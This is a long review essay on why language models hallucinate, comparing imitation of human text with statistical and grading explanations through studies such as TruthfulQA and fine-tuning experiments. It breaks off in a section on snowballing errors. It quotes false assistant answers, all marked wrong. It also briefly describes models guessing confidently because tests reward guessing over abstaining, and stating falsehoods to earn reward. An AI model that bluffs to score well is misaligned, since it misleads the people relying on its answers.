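# Hallucination in Language Models: Imitation of Human Text or General Statistical Pressure

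## What hallucination is and what the dispute is about

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations and disagree about their cause. Some attribute them to the errors and assertive style of the human text that the models learn from. Others attribute them to the statistics of learning from limited data and to tests that reward guessing, which would affect even a learner that had never seen human text.

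*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) opens with an example. In November 2025, the researchers asked three assistants, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials are not PGGB, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The authors, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, mark all three answers wrong. A diagram shows "Production Guild of Great Britain" and "I don't know" among the possible outputs, apparently as the acceptable ones.

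Developers train assistants like these in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, so a model that predicts tokens well also captures which passages are likely. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and whose training objective has no separate term for truth.

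Post-training is everything done after pretraining, including fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and not others. These steps turn the base model into an assistant. Developers also use them to reduce false statements, for example by training the model to abstain. An abstention is an answer that makes no claim about the fact asked for, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. All three assistants could have abstained on PGGB.

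### Which falsehoods count

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces as if it were true. Gibberish doesn't count because it isn't plausible, and an invented event in a short story the user requested doesn't count because the model isn't presenting it as true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, also focuses on plausible falsehoods and mentions a common rival definition, which is output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Both definitions require a ground truth, the standard against which an answer is true, false or unsupported, and this can be hard to establish for ordinary text. Research on summarization, including *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), divides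 hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict or misrepresent the source document, and extrinsic ones, which can't be checked against it.

None of this shows how the false statement arose, and quite different processes can produce the same kind of sentence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that grouping these processes together is unhelpful.

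An imitative falsehood is a false statement that a model makes because people often write it. For example, many people have written that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model that predicts human text well will tend to repeat the claim. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of questions that tests models for such falsehoods.

Reasoning errors are different because the model already has the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one. Part of the problem is that the model receives the word as tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues classify the miscount as an intrinsic hallucination, while Farquhar and colleagues would keep systematic reasoning failures separate.

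A lie also requires the speaker to believe the answer is false and to give it in order to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues put the word in quotation marks when they apply it to a model that states falsehoods to get a reward. Nothing in the PGGB answers suggests that an assistant had the right expansion and withheld it. But a guess stated without any sign of uncertainty comes close to a lie, because it doesn't tell the reader how likely it is to be right.

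The main remaining case is confabulation, a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge with an arbitrary answer. The PGGB replies look like confabulations. The standard example in the theoretical literature is a stranger's birthday, an arbitrary fact that nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

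### Where the word "confabulation" comes from

The term "confabulation" is much older than language models. It comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and doctors first used it when describing patients with damaged memories. *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to Korsakoff, who described patients who made false statements they believed were correct. He called these statements "pseudo-reminiscences", and Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin later wrote about confabulation. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a spontaneous, dream-like kind from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of research on false memories.

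Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage. Henry correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says that he and his wife adopted them, which is also false. He is sincere in all these answers. Bortolotti quotes a definition by the psychologists Coltheart and Turner that fits the modern debate well. In their definition, a person who lacks the answer to a question about their own behaviour or beliefs gives one anyway "rather than saying 'I don't know'", with no intention to deceive.

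A memory gap alone does not explain why patients confabulate. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues report that in Korsakoff's syndrome the confabulations tend to fade even when severe amnesia persists, and that healthy people do not usually confabulate when their memory fails. Most cases seem to involve a failure of executive control as well. This mechanism has no direct counterpart in a language model, but we can likewise ask why the model lacks the information and why it produces an answer anyway.

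Several writers have argued that "confabulation" suits models better than "hallucination" does. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination in psychiatry is a false perception, and language models perceive nothing. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text models but add that a model repeating an error from its training data is "simply misinformed" and does not confabulate. They say that models resemble patients in observable behaviour but that the mechanisms differ fundamentally. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* (2026) objects that "confabulation" presumes agency, much as "hallucination" presupposes perception.

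Farquhar and colleagues use the borrowed term "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which of several possible outputs the software draws. In their example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the correct variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. This test is convenient because it needs only repeated sampling. It is a little narrower than the idea of filling a gap, because it would miss a baseless date that a model gave every time. It also departs from some clinical usage, since an older definition by Talland, cited by Lorente-Rovira and colleagues, expressly excludes random guesses.

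### Two meanings of "confident"

People often describe hallucinations as confident falsehoods, but "confident" can refer to the probabilities inside the model or to the wording of its answer. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability near 1/365 and still answer only "15 June", which reads as a plain statement of fact.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often the outcomes occur. In an illustration that Kalai and colleagues borrow from the statistician Dawid, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. The birthday model meets this standard because it should get about ten dates right for 3,650 strangers, as its probabilities imply. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore be wrong 99.7 per cent of the time. Even a model that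 had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over every possible text would satisfy the weak form of calibration that Kalai and colleagues use in their proofs.

An assertive tone means stating something without a hedge, whatever probability the model assigns to it. The model in the birthday example could have printed "15 June, but that is a pure guess" with the same probabilities. A hedge can also warn about the wrong problem. ChatGPT said that PGGB "can stand for different things depending on context", which warns the reader that the abbreviation is ambiguous, but not that the phrase it offered might not exist.

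A model may also report its confidence as a percentage, and these reports can be accurate even when the answers are useless. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0 per cent confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but they say it hallucinates every time. It is debatable, though, whether a statement given with 0 per cent confidence is produced "as if it were true".

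An explanation of hallucination therefore has to account for both the false answer and the lack of a hedge. Missing data can explain why a model puts most of its probability on false dates. The lack of a hedge needs a further explanation, perhaps the way people write or the way developers score answers. The stage of training also matters. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

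### Two meanings of "imitation"

"Models hallucinate because they imitate their training data" sounds like a single claim, but it can mean either of two.

In the broad sense, any learner that fits a probability distribution to data imitates the data, because training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the examples, whatever the examples are. Statisticians call this density estimation. In the narrow sense, a model imitates when it picks up habits peculiar to human writers. These include common errors and human conventions, which are habits of writing or conversation such as giving references or answering the question asked. DeepSeek's "Of course!" is one such convention.

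A hypothetical table of random numbers shows the difference between the two. The table has a million rows, each pairing a serial number with a random four-digit number, and a model learns by next-token prediction on most of them. The model imitates only in the broad sense, because the table contains no opinions or manners to pick up. If it has fitted the data well and is asked for the number in a withheld row, it will spread its probability over the four-digit numbers and print one, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

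Kalai and colleagues rely on the broad sense. They say their analysis covers density estimation in general and does not depend on next-word prediction. In their view, producing text one word at a time matters no more, statistically, for a model than for a human speaker.

### What each explanation predicts

Explanations based on imitation of human text use "hallucination" in the narrow sense. They hold that a model repeats misconceptions because people wrote them down, and answers in an assertive tone because most of its sources did. They predict that a learner that never saw human text would not repeat those misconceptions, invent journal references or open with eager phrases. A strict version predicts that it would not fabricate at all. A looser version accepts that it would make errors, but predicts that they would not look like a person bluffing.

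Statistical explanations use the broad sense and predict that fabrication persists. Under certain assumptions, a base model's hallucination rate has an approximate lower bound set by the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. This holds even when the data contain no errors. The learner should do well on facts that recur often and badly on arbitrary facts that it saw once or never. Scoring can also encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". That is true for any learner graded this way, whatever data it learned from. These explanations are less useful for explaining style, and give no particular reason to expect "Of course!".

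The two families of explanation are compatible on much of this. Kalai and colleagues accept that models copy errors from their data, and treat this as a separate factor that they expect to raise error rates further. The disagreement is over whether confabulation can arise without human text.

A defender of the human-text account can fairly reply that every row in the random-number table contains a number, so a learner that prints a number for a withheld row is only following the format of its examples. It is copying a pattern in the data, even if the pattern doesn't come from human behavior, and it had no abstentions to copy. But the statistical argument is supposed to hold even when the training data contain many abstentions. If half the rows, chosen at random, read "unknown", a well-fitted learner should print "unknown" for about half of the withheld rows and an invented number for the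 rest.

Researchers can check predictions like this one with a synthetic task, in which a program generates the training or test set, so the experimenter knows every fact in it and how often each appears. The most informative version would include many "unknown" entries and no human prose.

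## Copying what people write, including their errors and their tone

The idea that models hallucinate because they imitate people combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that people write false things and a model learns them. The second is that people seldom write that they don't know something, so a model seldom does either. The third is that a model continues a text as its apparent author would, even if that author is mistaken.

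### Repeating common falsehoods

Suppose 60 per cent of the written answers to a question give a superstition and 40 per cent give the truth. A model that has fitted this text perfectly and samples its answers according to their probabilities will give the superstition 60 per cent of the time. If it always chooses the most probable answer, it will give the superstition every time. In both cases the model has learned its training text correctly, and the error comes from the text.

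Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans designed *TruthfulQA* to find falsehoods of this kind, which they contrast with failures of learning. For example, when they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643, and no popular belief explains that mistake. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication. For the same reason, it should repeat more superstitions, a trend they call inverse scaling.

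TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. A separate score measures whether the answer is informative.

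The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, but only 21 per cent of its answers were both true and informative. The human figures, 94 and 87 per cent, come from a single person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family of open models, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest answered with the superstition that you will have seven years of bad luck.

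That example suggests that small models may score well only because they say so little. Larger models were indeed more informative. But the same trend appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to prepared answers instead of having them write their own. No model did significantly better than random guessing in that version.

The researchers also picked many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the test might exploit that model's trouble with odd wording. Lin and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although they had not used it to filter the questions. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. When they paraphrased the original questions, scores hardly changed. This is good evidence against a problem with wording,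 but none of the three checks measures how often each misconception occurs in the training text, so the link to the data is still an inference.

These results no longer hold for newer models. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the TruthfulQA team in 2025, reports that the most capable models now tended to score highest, and that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Post-training accounts for part of the change, since base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which post-training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

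However, inverse scaling seems to have disappeared even among base models, although the team is unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers. This counts against the imitation account, because a closer fit to human text was supposed to make the problem worse. One possible reply is that people also write many corrections of popular myths, and a larger model may be better at predicting when a correction comes next. Another possibility is that the test questions were in newer models' training data. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA online. Across the 12 benchmarks they audited, leaked questions tended to inflate accuracy.

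The multiple-choice versions have other faults. In the original, several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so a test-taker could rule them out without knowing the answer. The 2025 version offers one true and one false answer instead. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of these answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it separated true from false answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. According to the study's project page, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 per cent of the false ones.

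Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is unavoidable, because the honest reply to a question about a myth is often "no". They also cite a small language model that reached 83 per cent after fine-tuning on answer options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes the same weakness in other popular tests and recommends having models write their own answers and a second model compare them with a reference. This method depends on good references, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's are wrong or outdated.

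The early results still show that a model can absorb popular misconceptions. But every question in the test is about something people get wrong, so the test can't measure what share of hallucinations arises this way.

### Leaving out the hedges

In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67 per cent of the time, hedged in 7.5 per cent of its responses and never declined to answer, according to Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. The imitation account explains this assertive tone with an argument in four steps:

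1. People usually write about things they know, and someone who doesn't know a fact seldom writes to say so.
2. Written text therefore contains many plain statements for every admission of ignorance.
3. A model fitted to that text produces plain statements and admissions in similar proportions.
4. The model lacks many facts that the writers had, so some of its plain statements concern things it never learned.

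The argument is plausible, but direct measurements are scarce. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted hedges in text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which is part of the Pile, a popular pretraining dataset. Phrases such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occurred 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times per million in questions. Phrases such as "I'm sure it's" seemed to be more common in questions. So people do hedge when they answer, but rarely. However, a person who writes "maybe it's the battery" is still offering an answer, and these figures don't measure how often people write "I don't know".

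Moderate evidence supports the idea that models reproduce the habits of their sources. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in several kinds of text and found that the mix varies widely. Newspapers, for instance, very often contain "100 per cent" because they quote people who say they are completely certain. The researchers then ranked the most common expressions in each kind of text and in the answers of six commercial models. The rank correlations ran from 0.33 to 0.53, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The researchers could not tell whether the models had trained on those particular texts.

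The rarity of written admissions of ignorance may matter less than the argument assumes. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training. Admissions of ignorance are common in this literature, but many are polite formulas. For example, an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer.

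The model learned to produce hedging phrases without learning when they apply. It hedged 8.3 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of question and 3.5 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones, where a warning would be more useful to the reader. The hedging rate showed no upward trend during training, even as the model got better at giving real historical events a higher probability than invented ones. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two rates only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

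If the result holds up, adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. The model would learn to say it where writers do, and writers say it when they don't know something themselves or want to be polite. The admission is useful only when it concerns something the model itself has failed to learn.

Fine-tuning can help a model match its stated confidence to its chance of being right. Ulmer and colleagues describe methods that estimate this chance, for example from the model's token probabilities or from how often it repeats an answer. Developers then add a suitable hedge to each answer and train the model on the result. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a fine-tuned GPT-3 stated confidence levels that were well calibrated, and moderately well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*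 (2024) found an average of 4.79 hedge words in responses to unanswerable questions and 1.67 in responses to answerable ones. At least some of those models were therefore expressing uncertainty, although the form of a question may show that it is unanswerable.

The main objection to the argument about tone is that post-training can also remove hedges. Ulmer and colleagues examined four datasets for fine-tuning assistants and found that expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of doubt in three of them, although many expressions were ambiguous. They also review work in which reward models, which predict the answers people prefer and are used to guide later training, scored plain statements higher than hedged ones. In the work they review, overconfident wording was also less pronounced in models without this training. So part of the assertive tone comes from what people like to read,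 not just from how rarely they hedge when they write.

### Writing as the implied author

A base model is trained on text by physicists, children, conspiracy theorists and novelists. When it continues a passage, it has to predict what that kind of author would write next. The 2022 essay *Simulators* described language models this way, and in 2023 Shanahan and colleagues argued that role play is the best way to understand chatbots' behaviour. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to current assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

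We can write the idea as a weighted average:

P(answer | text) = sum over authors of P(author | text) × P(answer | author, text)

Suppose there are only two kinds of author. A careful one states the mirror superstition 10 per cent of the time and a superstitious one 80 per cent. If the text so far fits both equally well, the model should state the superstition 45 per cent of the time. If the text already contains several superstitions, making the superstitious author 90 per cent likely, the figure rises to 73 per cent, even though the model's knowledge about mirrors is the same.

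The account therefore predicts that a model's error rate will depend on the implied author. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) extends this account by proposing that models group authors with shared features and use those groups to tell true statements from false ones. It reports supporting evidence from language models and a synthetic task.

The account also implies that a model can hide knowledge to play an ignorant character but can't acquire it by playing an expert. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found roughly this pattern. They asked six models graduate-level questions in subjects such as science, engineering and law while assigning them different characters. Telling a model that it was a world-class expert did not reliably improve accuracy, and telling it that it was an expert in the wrong field sometimes reduced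 it. Telling it that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler often lowered accuracy. The test is not decisive, because a model that follows instructions would also give worse answers when told to be a toddler, and an assistant may already be trying to answer like an expert without being told to.

*TruthfulQA* found that changing the prompt altered how truthful GPT-3 was, but not the share of its answers that were both true and informative. The gain in truthfulness must therefore have come from true but uninformative answers, so the prompt made the model more cautious without giving it new facts.

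The role a model plays also affects how much it hedges. Ulmer and colleagues asked six models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings. With no setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When the models played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty. Their knowledge of trivia had not changed, so the extra hedges look like deference.

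In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They wrote false statements that each figure would have believed. One of Darwin's was that an invisible aether carries light. They then examined the model during the role-play with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity.

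A prompt was enough to make the model adopt the identity in every trial, but the probe's readings changed little. Fine-tuning on 300 examples in character moved the readings for the false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 14 per cent of the time. A more intensive form of character training increased the shift to 0.12 and the rate of defence to 62 per cent. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a probe may be measuring something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself.

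If the probe is roughly right, a model playing Darwin usually still has the correct information, so its falsehoods differ from confabulations, where the information is missing. It is also debatable whether these falsehoods count as hallucinations when the user asked for the role-play.

A weakness of the role account as a general explanation is that we can imagine an author who would have written almost any false answer, so we need to specify in advance which author a text implies. The account may also fit future models less well. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make assistants less like characters learned from text.

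### Falsehoods that nobody wrote

Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007.

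No popular misconception exists about this dissertation, and the models are very unlikely to have found these titles in their training text. The same is true of the birthdays invented for Kalai and of "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". The models may have copied pieces of the titles, such as the common computer science phrases "online algorithms" and "machine learning", but copying and combining pieces is imitation only in the broad sense. A model trained on a table of random numbers would do it too.

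Tone and role can explain part of the model's wrong answer. A page about an academic's career normally gives a title, a university and a year, so a model that continues such a page will print all three without hedging. This explains why the answer looks like a dissertation title, but not why the model gives so much probability to wrong titles. Removing errors from the training text would not solve that problem, because Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model will make errors even when its training data contain none. The person who wrote the original page could also have looked up the title, while the model had to produce one from what it had learned.

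## Copying a source that knows more than the learner

Web pages about academics give the titles of their dissertations but not how the pages' writers found them, so a model trained on those pages learns to print a title whether or not it has the right one. This cause of hallucination depends on imitating a source, human or not, that acts on information the learner lacks.

Leo Gao argued in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) that training a model to reproduce an expert's recorded actions (behavior cloning) makes the model systematically overconfident when the expert knows more than it does, and underconfident when the expert knows less.

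### Two boxes and an expert

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a small game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A learner studies records of many games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not the information the expert had.

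Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the box opened. From the records, the learner can work out that

P(a = 1) = P(a = 2) = 1/2

P(prize | a = 1) = P(prize | a = 2) = 1

Both lines are correct predictions about the expert. A spectator can't tell which box the expert will open, but once the expert has opened one, the prize is certain to be in it.

Now the learner plays by itself. It can't see θ, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats its own pick as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

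P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) × P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

The learner therefore predicts the prize with certainty, and would have done the same after picking box 2, although the true chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It occurs even though the records contained no errors and the learner fitted them perfectly.

The mistake lies in the term P(a = 1 | θ = 1) = 1, which describes a player who knows θ. The learner picked without knowing θ, so its pick says nothing about where the prize is. In causal reasoning, do(a) marks an intervention, an action chosen independently of the hidden cause. With the pick marked this way, the calculation becomes

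P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = (1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/2) = 1/2

The last line adds the two possible cases, in which box 1 holds either the prize or the frog. This removes the false certainty, but the learner still guesses which box to open because the expert always opened one.

The error can compound over several turns. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a learner tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the learner also counts its own choice as evidence that machine 3 is the best, the probability rises to 33 per cent. A learner that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine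 in two of three 20-round sample runs. A learner that treated its choices as interventions ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three.

A language model is in a similar position because its context mixes the user's words with its own. When a person names a dissertation in writing, that is good evidence that they knew the title. After a model invents a title, it may continue as if someone who knew the title had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the model can learn what the expert knew from the rest of the context, for instance if the prompt includes the dissertation's title page.

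Their remedy is difficult to apply because it requires an expert to show, during training, what it would have done at each point as the learner makes its own moves. Records of past games generally can't supply this, since they only show what happened after the expert's own moves.

### Fine-tuning on answers the model doesn't know

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea of an information gap to fine-tuning. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts built up in pretraining. If a fine-tuning example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to answer from its stored facts. If an example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph lacks *Solo*, the model learns to give a title without having the fact stored. Both training answers are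 true, and the people who write the examples usually can't tell which facts the graph contains.

Schulman expected the same problem when the examples come from another model. A small model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions, but also to hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has more knowledge than the small model.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a related prediction on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took questions about people, places and works from a public dataset, sampled 170 answers to each from the base model, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside those sets.

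The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorised every example and the harm was large. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts fell from 37.5 to 25.8 per cent overall, and from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent on the facts that the base model had known best.

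A linear equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy on types of questions absent from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without knowledge.

They also took a set in which half the examples were unknown and replaced the answers to those examples with "I don't know". With training stopped at the best point, the model answered only 58.7 per cent of the test questions, and its accuracy on those was 61.8 per cent, up from 43.0 per cent when it answered every question. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, but right answers also fell, from 43 to about 36, because the model withheld some answers it would have got right.

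Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar examples, it can still reduce its training error by learning which answers are common among them. It then makes a "blind guess" based on those common answers whenever a question is unfamiliar.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C.

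Kang and colleagues labelled only the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity, the model gave the answer about equally often at all levels of familiarity. The model trained on Classical Chinese similarly learned phrases for expressing ignorance but not when to use them. Kang and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining in reinforcement learning, which changed how their model responded to unfamiliar questions.

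Kang's experiments support Schulman's argument more directly than Gekhman's do. They show that a model's response to a question it can't answer depends on the responses in its fine-tuning data to other questions it couldn't answer.

### Forgetting or a habit of guessing

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) has changed how we should read the 2024 results. The researchers repeated the basic experiment on three open models. In their main example, accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones, but didn't fall when they left the new facts out. They then asked whether the model had learned a habit of answering or had forgotten things.

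The loss of accuracy depended on what the new facts looked like, which it shouldn't if the cause were a habit of answering. The researchers taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". At a million facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points. The codes reduced it by no more than 4 points at any scale. With 10,000 facts, names that were part code reduced accuracy by an intermediate amount, and the loss was greater when the model's internal activity for the names was more similar to its activity for real cities.

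Most of the loss therefore seems to come from interference between similar facts. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can disturb what the model has stored about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model when its output probabilities drifted from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned the new facts almost as well. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with invented people in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* and found more damage when all the training facts of one type, such as universities, were new.

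These results weaken Gekhman's evidence for a learned habit of guessing. They don't refute Schulman's argument, which is mainly about questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions it could answer before fine-tuning.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on those questions in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the answers in a real dataset for training assistants into separate claims and quizzed the base model, Qwen 3 4B, on each factual one. They then built three training sets that differed in the share of claims the model knew. Each set used the same prompts and contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

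| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported, excluding refusals | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other examples stayed within its knowledge refused often, as Schulman's argument predicts. However, the effect wasn't proportional, since a training set with half its claims unknown was about as harmful as one with all of them unknown. The most accurate model also produced the fewest true statements. The test used one base model and didn't control for the fully known set having more claims per answer on average.

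Becker and colleagues tried to close the gap with a published method that trains a model on its own answers, and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. In biographies written by the model trained this way, 34 per cent of the claims were supported, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. A base model's own answers already contain falsehoods, and this method trains on them.

Schulman thought that fine-tuning could teach a model to express uncertainty, but that the model would need reinforcement learning to learn when to do so. Results from public versions of OLMo 3, an open model, partly support this view. On the same biography test, Becker and colleagues counted 9 refusals after fine-tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7 to 51.8 per cent. But most of the increase in refusals came from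 preference training, before reinforcement learning.

### Defending an earlier mistake

Once a model has made a false claim, it may add others to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said no, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

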